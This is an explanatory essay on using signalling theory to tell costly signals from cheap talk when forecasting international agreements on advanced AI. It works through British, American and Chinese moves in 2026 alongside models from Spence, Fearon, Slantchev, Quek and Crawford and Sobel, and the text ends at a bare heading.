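# Telling Costly Signals from Cheap Talk in AI Diplomacy

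## What an observer of AI diplomacy is trying to find out

AI diplomacy is how governments deal with one another over artificial intelligence. They hold summits, sign declarations, open talks and may one day conclude treaties. People who forecast its results want to know whether governments will ever agree to limit or inspect the most advanced systems, and they have to judge this mostly from what governments say and do beforehand. They can sort this evidence using signalling theory, which economists and political scientists developed to study how someone with private knowledge can convince others of it. According to the theory, a statement or action reveals a government's intentions only to the extent that a government with different intentions would have been less likely to say or do the same.

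Britain provided a good test case in the autumn of 2026. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI. He called for urgent international agreement on four "guardrails", including independent checks on AI developers (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Five weeks earlier, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had announced an extra £120 million for the country's AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful AI models before companies release them (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Someone who had put the chance of a serious international agreement at 10% had to decide whether the speech, or the money for a domestic testing body, should change that number. People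 usually treat money as evidence and dismiss talk, which is often right but less reliable in this case than it looks.

A few bodies recur in news about AI diplomacy. The G20 consists of nineteen large economies, the European Union and the African Union. Its leaders meet once a year under a rotating presidency, and its decisions do not bind its members. The United States holds the presidency in 2026 and will host the leaders on 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). Britain takes over for 2027. A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and moved on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Governments and AI companies attend, and the hosts usually seek signatures for a declaration. Several countries also have AI institutes that test advanced models and study their risks. The British and American institutes cannot commit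 their countries to a treaty. Britain's AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026.

### The event to forecast

The event that matters here is a substantive agreement, meaning an international one that limits the development of advanced AI or opens it to inspection. Without limits or inspection, every developer could carry on as before. Others must also be able to detect a breach of the agreement's obligations, because otherwise a government that meant to cheat would sign as readily as one that meant to comply.

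A forecaster still has to add a date and a list of parties. American and Chinese companies lead the development of AI, so an agreement among countries with no leading developers could meet the definition of a substantive agreement and change very little. A forecaster could instead ask whether the United States and China will both be parties to a substantive agreement by the end of 2028, which someone can later settle.

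Most of what AI diplomacy produces falls short of this. In early September 2026, the G20's ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and issued a communiqué, a text that officials negotiate until every delegation accepts it. The host announced it in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that the ministers endorsed principles meant to speed up innovation, investment and growth. Principles of that kind don't restrict what anyone can do.

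Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, China and the United States agreed to a dialogue to "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The American side called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel is more concrete than the dialogue and could matter a great deal in a crisis. But a promise to talk does not restrict what either country builds, and a government that kept quiet about an incident only it knew of would be hard to catch.

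Voluntary pledges by companies fail for the simpler reason that a company can withdraw without breaking any obligation. When Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by AISI, a company could accept in December and withdraw in January.

A forecaster who counts a step like the opening of talks as an agreement announces success too early and also inflates the base rate. The base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened, and it is the usual starting point for the next forecast. Such steps can still be evidence. An inspection treaty between Washington and Beijing would almost certainly need years of talks first, so the opening of talks makes such a treaty somewhat more likely. How much more depends on how often governments open talks that end without an agreement.

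### Why a government's intentions are hard to read

An observer of AI diplomacy wants to learn whether a government would accept a substantive agreement and carry it out. The government knows at least roughly what it would accept, but outsiders have to infer it from signals. A signal is a statement or action from which others infer something the sender knows and they do not. Theorists call the hidden fact the sender's type. Treating a government as having a single type is a simplification, because cabinets disagree and elections replace them.

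An observer learns little by asking governments whether they are willing to cooperate, because the willing and the unwilling have reason to give the same answer. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, describes this problem in what he calls reassurance, in which one state tries to convince another that their goals are compatible. Only a state whose goals really are compatible benefits from cooperation itself. But a state with incompatible goals also gains from looking cooperative, since a trusting rival will not take costly precautions against it and will be easier to exploit later. In AI, a government that planned to race ahead would benefit if its rivals slowed down, and speaking warmly about shared risks might help persuade them to do so.

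Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Honest and dishonest senders can both send it, so on its own it does little to separate them. A costly signal is a message or action whose cost would deter a sender who lacks the intention it conveys. As Yoder points out, a signal is more credible the greater its net cost would be to a dishonest sender, even if an honest sender bears no cost at all. A government that invites foreign inspectors into its largest data centres gives up some secrecy if it means to comply with an agreement, but it gives up its whole plan if it means to train forbidden models there. An expensive new laboratory costs both kinds of government the same, so an observer cannot tell from the expense alone which kind is building it.

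CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in a 2023 brief and listed four sources of cost: tied hands, sunk costs, installment costs and reducible costs. The brief defines a signal as costly if the sender would lose something by backing down. That definition leaves out sunk costs, which are gone whether or not the sender backs down. A better test, which covers all four, is whether the cost would deter an insincere sender.

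Even a good costly signal is only probabilistic evidence of sincerity, because some insincere governments will send it and some sincere ones will not. Yoder argues that the second problem is especially bad when a government is trying to reassure a rival, because the most prominent cooperative signals leave even an honest sender more vulnerable. A government that would gladly sign an inspection treaty may still refuse to open its data centres before its rival does, so its refusal would not prove bad faith.

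The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo quote his definitions in a roundtable on his work that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. Signals get their meaning from an understanding among the actors, and the sender issues them to shape how others see it. Indices carry some inherent evidence, because observers believe them to be "inextricably linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions". Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, describes indices as too costly, or too integral to an actor's make-up, to fake. A communiqué is a signal. The number of engineers a government employs who could inspect a data centre is closer to an index, because the government hired them to do a job and foreign observers usually aren't counting them.

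Snyder adds that scholars now commonly call the same two things cheap talk and costly signals. The terms match only loosely, because a government that sends a costly signal wants others to read it, whereas an index may be something nobody meant to send. The same act can also change category. Spending on AI testing looks like an index when it appears only in a budget table. But on 30 November the Prime Minister's Office cited £500 million of Budget money for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services in the same release as Burnham's call for an agreement, which made the spending also part of the message. Indices are hard to manipulate but not impossible, and a government that knows observers watch its budgets has a reason to make them look good.

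### From observation to forecast

Forecasters can put all this into numbers with a likelihood ratio: how probable an observation is if an agreement is coming, divided by how probable it is if none is coming. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a short form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 10% forecast means odds of 1 to 9. An observation with a likelihood ratio above 1 raises the forecast, and one with a ratio below 1 lowers it. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, however dramatic the observation was.

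In an invented example, an observer starts with a 10% forecast that an agreement is coming, or odds of 1 to 9. Leaders call for international rules in 90% of the cases where an agreement is coming and in 60% of the cases where none is. The ratio of those rates is 1.5, so a call for rules raises the odds to 1.5 to 9 and the forecast to about 14%. An invitation to foreign inspectors is rarer in both cases but much stronger evidence. A government would issue one in 30% of the cases where an agreement is coming and in 5% of the others. That ratio is 6, so an invitation raises the odds to 6 to 9 and the forecast to 40%.

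On the same figures, a missing speech lowers the forecast more than a missing invitation does. If no invitation arrives, the ratio is 70% to 95%, and the forecast falls only to about 8%. If a leader fails to make even the speech, the ratio is 10% to 40%, and the forecast falls below 3%. Nearly every willing government makes such a speech, so an observer learns little from hearing one but a good deal from its absence.

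This is why the American position matters so much to Burnham's proposal. In September, hours after President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, Burnham offered the assembly Britain as an "honest broker" for global AI standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Earlier that month, a White House official had said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. The US government was not offering even cheap talk in support. Some of this may be posturing, since Yoder notes that states in coercive bargaining, where each side wants concessions over something they both value, gain by exaggerating how far apart they are. Still, an administration that wanted inspections would have had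 little reason to lobby in advance against the bodies that might carry them out.

Britain has also passed up chances for cheap talk. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that on 22 September Britain had still not signed a Finland-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control. Ten weeks later, Burnham made human control his central principle. The inconsistency is awkward but not damning, because the declaration also called for mandatory measures before release, and Britain may have objected to those or preferred to lead its own effort.

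Learning one government's type is also only part of forecasting an agreement that needs several governments. Suppose a forecaster thought before Burnham's speech that Britain was 80% likely to be willing, and that no agreement could happen without Britain. If the speech raises the 80% to 90% and changes nothing else, the forecast of an agreement rises from, say, 10% to 11.25%.

The £120 million is hard to interpret for a different reason. The observer cannot tell which concern motivated the spending, a problem Yoder calls issue ambiguity. HM Treasury said the money would pay for testing new AI systems and developing technical standards, and an inspection treaty would need both. But the Treasury announced it alongside a biosecurity laboratory and a "National Cyber Shield", in a package to protect the country from AI-enabled threats. A government that cared about cyberattacks at home and had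 no interest in a treaty would have been just as willing to spend the money. The spending is decent evidence that British ministers take AI risk seriously, but weak evidence that an agreement is coming. On these facts, neither the speech nor the money should move a forecast by more than a point or two.

### The addressee and the forecaster

Most signalling theory is about an addressee, usually a rival government whose behaviour the sender hopes to change. A forecaster is an outside observer who sees only the public part of the exchange and has to guess at the rest. The addressee may also have intelligence reports and private assurances to compare with the public statements, and can test the sender by making an offer.

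Some of the public part may also mean less to an outsider than to its intended audience. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signaling* notes that ambiguous language can let a speaker deny a meaning that only listeners with a shared background will catch. Diplomats write much of their prose this way. The entry also observes that the presence of third parties affects which signals people choose to send, and a prime minister always has third parties listening. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham spoke days after a cyberattack, which he linked to AI, had forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. British voters had reason to want a firm statement that week, regardless of how Beijing or Washington interpreted it.

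*Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2024) shows that words can also be credible without being costly when three or more states are involved. If a third state speaks up for a "protégé" in a dispute, its words may change how the protégé behaves, and that effect makes them believable. Public American support for a British plan might work similarly. It could encourage London to hold out for stricter terms, so Washington would have reason not to offer support it didn't mean.

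The forecaster's question also differs from that of the rival government receiving the signal. The rival wants to know whether it can trust the sender once both have signed, while the forecaster wants to know whether they will sign at all. That depends as much on the rival's beliefs as on the sender's sincerity. If Britain or China sends an honest signal and the other side misreads it, no agreement follows. If the other side believes a dishonest signal, the two may well sign an agreement that the dishonest party then breaks. Yarhi-Milo argues that political leaders and intelligence services, even in the same state, will differ over which indicators are credible, because perceptual biases and organisational interests affect their judgment. A forecaster who has judged a signal correctly may therefore still get the forecast wrong if the official who decides was watching a different indicator.

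## How cost makes an action informative

A costly action reveals a government's intentions only if a sincere government would take it and an insincere one would not. Theorists say such a signal separates the two types. Many costly actions fail this test because both types find them worthwhile or neither does.

Suppose a government wants its rivals to believe that it would carry out an AI agreement. Being believed is worth 10 (in arbitrary units) to a sincere government, because it gets the agreement it wants. It is worth only 4 to an insincere one, which gains a few years in which trusting rivals take fewer precautions. Now suppose the rivals will believe any government that spends 6 on a project and can never recover the money, which makes it a sunk cost. A sincere government comes out 4 ahead by spending, while an insincere one would lose 2 and so does not spend. The rivals can therefore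 tell which type they face by whether the government spends the money.

A cost of 3 would be too low, because the sincere government would gain 7 by paying it and the insincere one would gain 1. Both would pay, so the rivals would have no reason to believe either. In this example, the cost must be between 4 and 10 to deter only the insincere government.

A sunk cost can separate the two governments because the honest one values being believed at 10 and the dishonest one at only 4. If both valued it at 10, no sunk cost could tell them apart, since both would pay anything less than 10 and neither would pay more. A dishonest government racing to build the most powerful AI might even gain more from a rival's misplaced trust than an honest government gains from an agreement. If it valued being believed at 15, only the dishonest government would pay a cost of 12.

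Unlike a sunk cost, a penalty for backing out falls only on a government that breaks its word. Suppose the government spends nothing now but accepts a penalty of 8 if it later backs out. The sincere government never incurs the penalty and keeps the full 10. The insincere one gains 4 from being believed and loses 8 when it backs out, which leaves it 4 worse off than if it had made no promise, so only the sincere government has reason to make one. If both types gained 10 from being believed, a sunk cost could not separate them, but a penalty above 10 still would.

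But someone has to notice the breach and impose the penalty. If a cheating government has an even chance of being caught, its expected loss is 4, which cancels its gain. If the chance is any lower, it will make the promise and break it. A sincere government also risks the penalty. If it sees a one-in-four chance of losing office to a party that would tear up the agreement, and it cares what happens to the country afterward, its expected loss is 2.

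### Spence's job market

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out this logic for hiring. An employer cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them, and every applicant has reason to claim to be highly productive. Spence showed how education could solve this problem even if it taught nobody anything useful.

In Spence's example, less productive workers produce 1 and able ones produce 2, and the employer pays people what it expects them to produce. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the able group 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would net 0.5 by getting that much education, so they do better to skip it and earn 1. An able applicant would net 1.25, which beats 1. Both groups act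 as the employer expected, so it has no reason to change the rule. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would also separate the groups.

Spence's applicants value the higher wage equally but differ in what the signal costs them, whereas the two governments above faced the same cost but differed in what they gained. Either difference can lead the two types to act differently, which lets observers tell them apart. An invitation to foreign inspectors is like Spence's signal because it costs a dishonest government more than an honest one.

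Spence also noted that a characteristic may be a signal for some types of job and not for others, because the cost of acquiring it may correlate with one ability but not another. Similarly, the £120 million for AISI can be evidence of concern about AI risk without being evidence of support for a treaty.

Because a wide range of thresholds can work in diplomacy too, what a government must do to be believed depends partly on what its audience has come to expect, and the audience may expect more than it needs to. If governments came to regard on-site inspection as the proof of good faith, a sincere government that offered remote monitoring might look evasive, even though remote monitoring would have been enough to deter a cheat from making the same offer.

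Signalling can also be wasteful. If half the applicants in Spence's example are able and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With the threshold at 1.5 units of education, able applicants net 1.25 and the others get 1, so both groups are worse off than they would be without signalling. An able applicant still has to study, because otherwise they would now earn only 1.

Spence's employer hires repeatedly, finds out how productive each worker turned out to be, and corrects its beliefs. A forecaster of AI treaties can't do the same, because nobody has watched dozens of governments send signals about AI agreements and then seen which ones kept their word. But governments meet often enough to build a reputation for honest signalling, while the people Spence was writing about enter the market too rarely. A government that lies about AI may find it harder to get a trade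 deal.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

International relations scholars were already familiar with the idea that a state could gain by restricting its own choices. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on the subject, recounts that Thomas Schelling used game theory in the 1950s to explain how states could make their commitments more credible by tying their hands. (Reiter himself thinks states usually avoid doing so.) But the field lacked a clear account of how tying hands differed from spending money to make a point.

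*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can convince other states of their interests. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive straight away. Or they can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which domestic political audiences will impose on them if they fail to follow through. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) traces both categories to Spence, who in 1976 discussed signals like education alongside "contingent contracts", in which the seller's payment depends on the quality the buyer later finds.

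Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between signalling and commitment, which scholars had often confused. A pure sunk cost reveals what a government already wants but cannot affect what it does later, because the money is gone either way. Tied hands can also reveal what a government wants, but they change its incentives too, so a government with second thoughts may carry on because backing out would now do it too much harm. Both effects matter to a forecaster because an agreement can come from governments that wanted it all along or from governments that could no longer get out of it.

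Fearon modeled each mechanism as a game and reached two main results. The first is that leaders never bluff in equilibrium, meaning when each side is responding as well as it can to the other. They do not incur a cost to send a signal, or stake their reputation on one, and then back down when challenged. With tied hands, this is because a leader who cares a great deal about the issue can stake an enormous amount on standing firm, expecting never to lose it, while a leader who cares less dares not risk as much.

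The second result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. A leader who ties their hands loses nothing by it if the other side yields, but if the other side refuses, a leader who has made retreat too damaging will fight.

A milder version of this danger applies to AI treaties, though nobody is threatening war to get one. A strong public commitment can be evidence of sincerity and still make a deal less likely. For example, a prime minister who has promised voters to accept nothing less than on-site inspections will struggle to settle for remote monitoring, even if it is the most the other side will grant and much better than no agreement.

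Fearon recognised that the first result fit poorly with history, because states do sometimes bluff. He left it as a puzzle why they do so when the reasoning in the models rules it out.

### Why bluffing happens anyway

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, answered that real military signals rarely belong to one category. Mobilising an army sinks costs because it costs money whatever happens next. It also ties hands because it improves the chances of victory, which makes fighting more attractive relative to backing down. Fearon had acknowledged that troops have military uses and guessed that the no-bluffing result would survive in a model that allowed for this, but Slantchev built such a model and found that the result did not hold.

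In the model, one state (the holder) has a territory that another (the challenger) may want. Only the challenger knows how much it values the territory, on a scale from 0 to 1. The holder first decides how much to spend on defence, and the challenger then decides whether to mobilise and how heavily. If the challenger mobilises, the holder can give way or resist. If the holder resists, the challenger must attack or back down.

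Slantchev works through a case in which war would be costly for the challenger. The territory's holder spends only 0.07 on defence, and a mobilisation costing 0.33 is enough to make it give way. Challengers that value the territory at less than 0.33 do nothing, because mobilising would cost more than the prize. Those that value it at more than about 0.42 mobilise and would fight if the holder resisted. Those in between also mobilise, but they are bluffing and would back down.

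Determined challengers could distinguish themselves from bluffers by mobilising on a scale that bluffers can't afford. In Fearon's version they would, because raising the stakes was free. Here they don't, because every extra soldier costs money and the holder is going to give way anyway. The holder could deter the bluffers by spending about 0.28 on defence instead of 0.07, but that isn't worth the extra money. It knows there is a 13% chance that a challenger that has mobilised is bluffing, but it gives way because there is an 87% chance that the challenger is determined.

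Slantchev's example also shows that a signal can be very good evidence even when bluffers are common enough to matter. Every challenger that would fight mobilises, and so does about one in five of those that would not. The likelihood ratio of a mobilisation is therefore a little under 5, which would raise the forecast that a challenger will fight from 10% to about 34%.

Bluffing also disappears in a second case, where the challenger gives up little by going to war. The holder now spends 0.25 on defence, and a challenger would have to spend 0.50 to make it give way, which is too much for a bluff to be worthwhile. But some challengers fight for the territory rather than spend that much to get it peacefully, and the chance of war rises from zero to 19%.

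The bluffs in Slantchev's model succeed because nobody tests them, and the same could happen in AI diplomacy. A government could offer to open its data centres if its rival does the same, confident that the rival will refuse. It would look cooperative without having to show whether it meant the offer. An observer should therefore give such an offer much more weight once the rival has accepted it.

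### Quek's four mechanisms

For two decades, most research on costly signals used Fearon's two categories, sunk costs and tied hands. Quek noticed that they differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on the sender's later conduct. A sender bears a sunk cost immediately, whatever happens next, but bears a tied-hands cost later, and only if it fails to follow through. Separating these two differences gives four combinations. Quek called the two that Fearon's categories leave out installment costs and reducible costs. The examples below apply all four to AI.

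| | The sender bears the cost whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **The cost falls now** | Sunk cost: building a laboratory to test AI models | Reducible cost: training inspectors for a treaty that does not exist yet |
| **The cost falls later** | Installment cost: running the laboratory each year | Tied hands: publicly promising to accept inspections and facing a political price for refusing them |

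Most real actions combine several of these. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building it sinks a cost, and running it commits the United States to years of further payments. Those payments are large, so they make up much of the signal. By Quek's rough estimate, keeping nuclear weapons at one NATO base costs about $260 million a year, while building the specialised storage for them at existing European airbases cost $384 million in total.

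Quek adds that announcing a base creates no sunk cost. Until construction starts, the government has only committed itself to future costs. Similarly, AISI's £120 million becomes a sunk cost only as the institute spends it, and the amount can change at any step of the public budget process between the announcement and the spending.

The main weakness of installment costs is that the sender can sometimes stop paying them. Some are almost impossible to escape, as when dismantling a facility would cost more than keeping it open, but others last only as long as the sender chooses to pay. Quek points out that a promise to pay this second kind may need tied hands to support it. For instance, a government could write an institute's funding into law so that cutting it would require a public vote.

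A reducible cost is more like a deposit. In the numerical example, suppose the government pays 6 now and gets all of it back if it carries out the agreement. The sincere government ends up with the full 10, as it did with the penalty. The insincere one gains 4 but forfeits the 6, a net loss of 2. Because it has already paid, nobody has to catch it cheating or organise a punishment.

According to Quek, senders can recover the cost in three ways. They may have paid early for something they would have needed anyway, as a state does when it buys weapons before a war. They may have lowered the cost of following through, as with shelters that would protect civilians in a war without helping to win it. Or they may benefit politically later, when events vindicate an unpopular decision. In AI diplomacy, a government could pay early by training inspectors before they are needed. It could lower the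 cost of compliance by developing ways to check what a data centre is doing without exposing company secrets. And a minister who was attacked for restraining domestic AI companies would look far-sighted if a treaty followed.

Quek finds reducible costs in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba, he also said that the families of American personnel were leaving the base at Guantánamo. Soviet military intelligence then reported an order to prepare American hospitals for casualties, and Khrushchev received the report shortly before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. Evacuating families and preparing hospitals made a war less painful for the United States but did not make an American victory more likely, and both measures would have been largely pointless if no war came. The hospital report was one of three pieces of intelligence that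 reached Khrushchev at about the same time, so nobody can say how much it mattered on its own.

Spending on a future treaty shows sincerity only if a government that later refused the treaty would lose what it spent. Much of what governments spend on AI would still be useful to them without one. Engineers who could inspect a foreign data centre can also test models at home, so a government that hired them and then refused a treaty would lose very little. Observers should look for spending that makes no sense without an agreement, such as training in treaty procedures or equipment useful only for checking another country's compliance.

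### How people respond to the four mechanisms

Quek tested whether people find these signals convincing, in four online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. All the participants read about two unnamed countries in a territorial dispute. Country X threatens to go to war unless Country Z withdraws. Each participant read about only one of the four kinds of cost, which Quek set at random to 0, 2 or 10 on a scale running from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

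| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three, only a high cost raised the ratings. With a low cost, the ratings fell slightly, though by amounts that could be due to chance. With reducible costs, even a cost of 2 raised the average rating by almost a full point.

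Quek concludes that all four mechanisms can improve credibility when the costs are high. The evidence for installment costs is thin. A high installment cost improved credibility more than a low one, by a margin that was just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but not clearly more than no cost (p = 0.147). Quek suggests that people discount future costs. They may also suspect that the sender will stop paying. If foreign officials think the same way, they will find an AI institute's running costs less convincing than the same amount spent up front.

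Comparisons between the rows are risky because the average credibility of a costless threat, which ought to be the same in every experiment, ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how Quek described it. That spread is much wider than the 0.46 effect of tying hands. Reducible costs produced the steepest rise partly because they started from the lowest point. At a cost of 10, they were about as convincing as tied hands.

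The failure of small costs fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. Participants knew that the scale went up to 10, so they could see that a country paying 2 had chosen not to pay more. A government could reveal a lack of resolve in the same way if it said AI threatens everyone's survival and then spent a modest sum on the threat. Whether a sum looks modest depends on what the audience thinks the government could have spent, which is harder to judge in a national budget than on a ten-point scale.

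The experiments have several limits. Participants judged a military threat, whereas AI diplomacy is mostly about promises to cooperate. They also knew exactly what the signal had cost. They were members of the public, although Quek cites a study in which an elite sample responded to costly signals in much the same way. The most important limit for a forecaster is that Quek measured whether people believed the signals but could not measure whether they were right to believe them.

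An earlier experiment by Quek, published in 2016, addressed that question more directly. In the game, senders who had been given a strong reason to stand firm were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so the payment did carry information. But receivers were just as likely to give way without the payment as with it. A forecaster may therefore learn from a sunk cost that the rival government ignores, which should worry anyone who relies on signals to bring governments together.

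### When AI changes the stakes

All these models take the value of cheating as fixed, but AI might change it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies Quek's four mechanisms to an extreme version of the problem, in which the United States is on course to build AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. Its rivals might attack first to stop it from doing so, so the United States would want to convince them that it would not use such power against them.

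A penalty has to deter the sender even after it has acquired the new power, a difficulty that Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. In the numerical example, a penalty of 8 deterred a government that stood to gain 4 by cheating. If powerful AI raised that gain to 40, the government could make its promise, wait, and then gain far more than it lost by breaking it. The penalty could also shrink. Sums of money that look enormous today might seem trivial in an economy that AI had made many times richer, and other states can punish a cheat only if they still have some power over it.

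The other difficulty is the type shift problem. Standard models assume that a government's type stays the same, but leaders can change their minds or be replaced in elections. Even an honest signal from this year's government may be weak evidence about the next one. Patell and Guest also suggest that overwhelming power might itself make a government more aggressive.

Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs and other signals that only convey information will be less effective here, because an aggressive government would willingly accept the losses and wait for its chance to act. Signals that change the sender's incentives are more promising, but the penalties might have to be larger than any politician would accept. They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the hostile act difficult or impossible instead of penalizing it.

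They acknowledge that their scenario is the hardest case. Weaker reassurance might be enough if rivals doubt that AI could ever confer such power, or that the United States would abuse it. An ordinary agreement to inspect data centres also requires less reassurance, since it would operate before anyone had that kind of advantage. But the gain from cheating on such an agreement probably grows as AI becomes more capable, so a signal that was convincing in 2023 may have to be costlier to convince anyone now.

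### Costly signals in AI policy since 2023

CSET's October 2023 brief, *Decoding Intentions*, took its four kinds of cost from Quek and suggested AI examples of each. Governments could tie their hands with policy statements, votes in international bodies or public commitments to test models. They could sink costs by building test facilities or requiring developers to obtain licences. Tools to account for the chips in data centres and long-running verification of AI systems would create installment costs. Investment in interpretable models would be a reducible cost.

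Some of these examples fit the idea of a costly signal better than others. A licensing rule costs the companies that need licences far more than it costs the government, which can also repeal the rule. A vote in an international body commits a government only if somebody would penalize it for reversing its position.

CSET's three case studies covered military AI and autonomous weapons, the American government's promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' releases of large language models. CSET found that costs can be accidental. By tying AI to human rights and privacy, the United States sent a strong message about its values, but it also risked alienating partners who did not share those values and being called hypocritical if it fell short of them. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that the openness needed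 for a clear signal can conflict with privacy and security.

The most prominent later step in the military case was a statement in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave the other a way to verify this, so a government that intended to automate its nuclear forces could have made the same statement.

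The case of democratic AI ended when Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Biden had signed the order just after CSET published its brief. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) describes a December 2023 article in which CSET researcher Owen Daniels discussed the order and stressed the need for clear signals in AI policy. Biden may have been entirely sincere, but the order bound only a president who wanted to keep it, and his successor lost little by dropping it. An observer in 2023 could have allowed for this type shift problem by asking what a successor would lose by reversing the policy.

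In the company case, CSET contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 with its competitor Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot, Claude, until others had released similar products. The delay was a sunk cost, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. It was better evidence of what the company wanted in 2022 than of what it would do once it had far more money at stake, and Anthropic has since released a series of models that compete at the frontier. According to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in the summer of 2026 for "pacing the frontier", including placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Making that call cost Anthropic little compared with letting the evaluators in, which would cost a company more if it had something to hide.

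## What declarations can reveal

Governments give up little by making most of their statements about AI, just as Anthropic gave up little when Amodei called for outside evaluators. Such statements can still carry information if the speaker has some reason not to lie, and theorists have found several such reasons. They help explain why only a few statements about AI since 2023 deserve a forecaster's attention.

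### Why honest messages are often vague

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver whose decision affects them both. The sender's message is cheap talk, but Crawford and Sobel showed that it can still be informative if the two want similar things. The closer their interests, the more precise the message can be.

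In an example based on theirs, British testers discover how dangerous a new AI model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Britain reports to another government, which decides how strictly to control the model on the same scale. That government wants the strictness to match the danger exactly, while Britain wants controls 0.1 stricter. If the other government believed any number it heard, Britain would report 0.5 when the danger was 0.4. The other government would expect this and subtract 0.1, so Britain would add 0.2 instead, and soon the other government could learn nothing about the danger from Britain's reports.

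Britain can still say honestly whether the danger is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above it). The other government sets controls at 0.15, the middle of the low range, if it hears "low", and at 0.65 if it hears "high". Suppose the danger is 0.2 and Britain would like controls of 0.3. Britain tells the truth because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. Exaggerating would bring much stricter controls than even Britain wants.

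If Britain wanted controls only 0.05 stricter, it could use three levels instead of two. If it wanted them at least 0.25 stricter, the other government would have no reason to believe anything it said.

Vague language in a joint statement may therefore be the most that two governments with different aims can honestly tell each other, or it may convey nothing. The model always allows an outcome in which the receiver ignores the message and the sender, knowing this, has no reason to make it meaningful.

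In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows how far the sender's interests differ from its own. In AI diplomacy, that difference is what outside forecasters most want to find out, so the model is less helpful to them. Its result applies better to allied institutes sharing test results than to rivals professing goodwill.

### The value of being believed next time

Rivals may have another reason to be honest. The political scientist Anne Sartori argued in *The Might of the Pen* (2002) that a state caught bluffing will find it harder to convince anyone in its next dispute. So a state that wants to be believed on important matters will sometimes give way on a minor one rather than bluff. Trager (2010) retells one of Sartori's examples in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*. In 1968, President Johnson distinguished American interests in Berlin, which were vital, from those in Czechoslovakia, which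 were not. An empty threat over Czechoslovakia could have given the United States a reputation for bluffing and weakened its position in Berlin.

A false declaration hurts the liar only if others find out about it and the liar cares about being believed later. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 could meet both conditions. A government that used it to deny an accident, and was then found out, might struggle to be believed in a later emergency of its own. A promise to "strengthen cooperation" fails the first condition, because nobody can show that it was a lie.

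Daryl Press disputed the importance of reputation in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He studied how leaders judged their opponents' threats before the Second World War and in the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba. He concluded that they looked at the opponent's current power and interests and gave little weight to whether it had kept its word before. If officials judge promises about AI in the same way, a reputation for honesty matters less than Sartori's theory implies, and the power shift problem would make it matter even less.

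### Admitting that some things matter less

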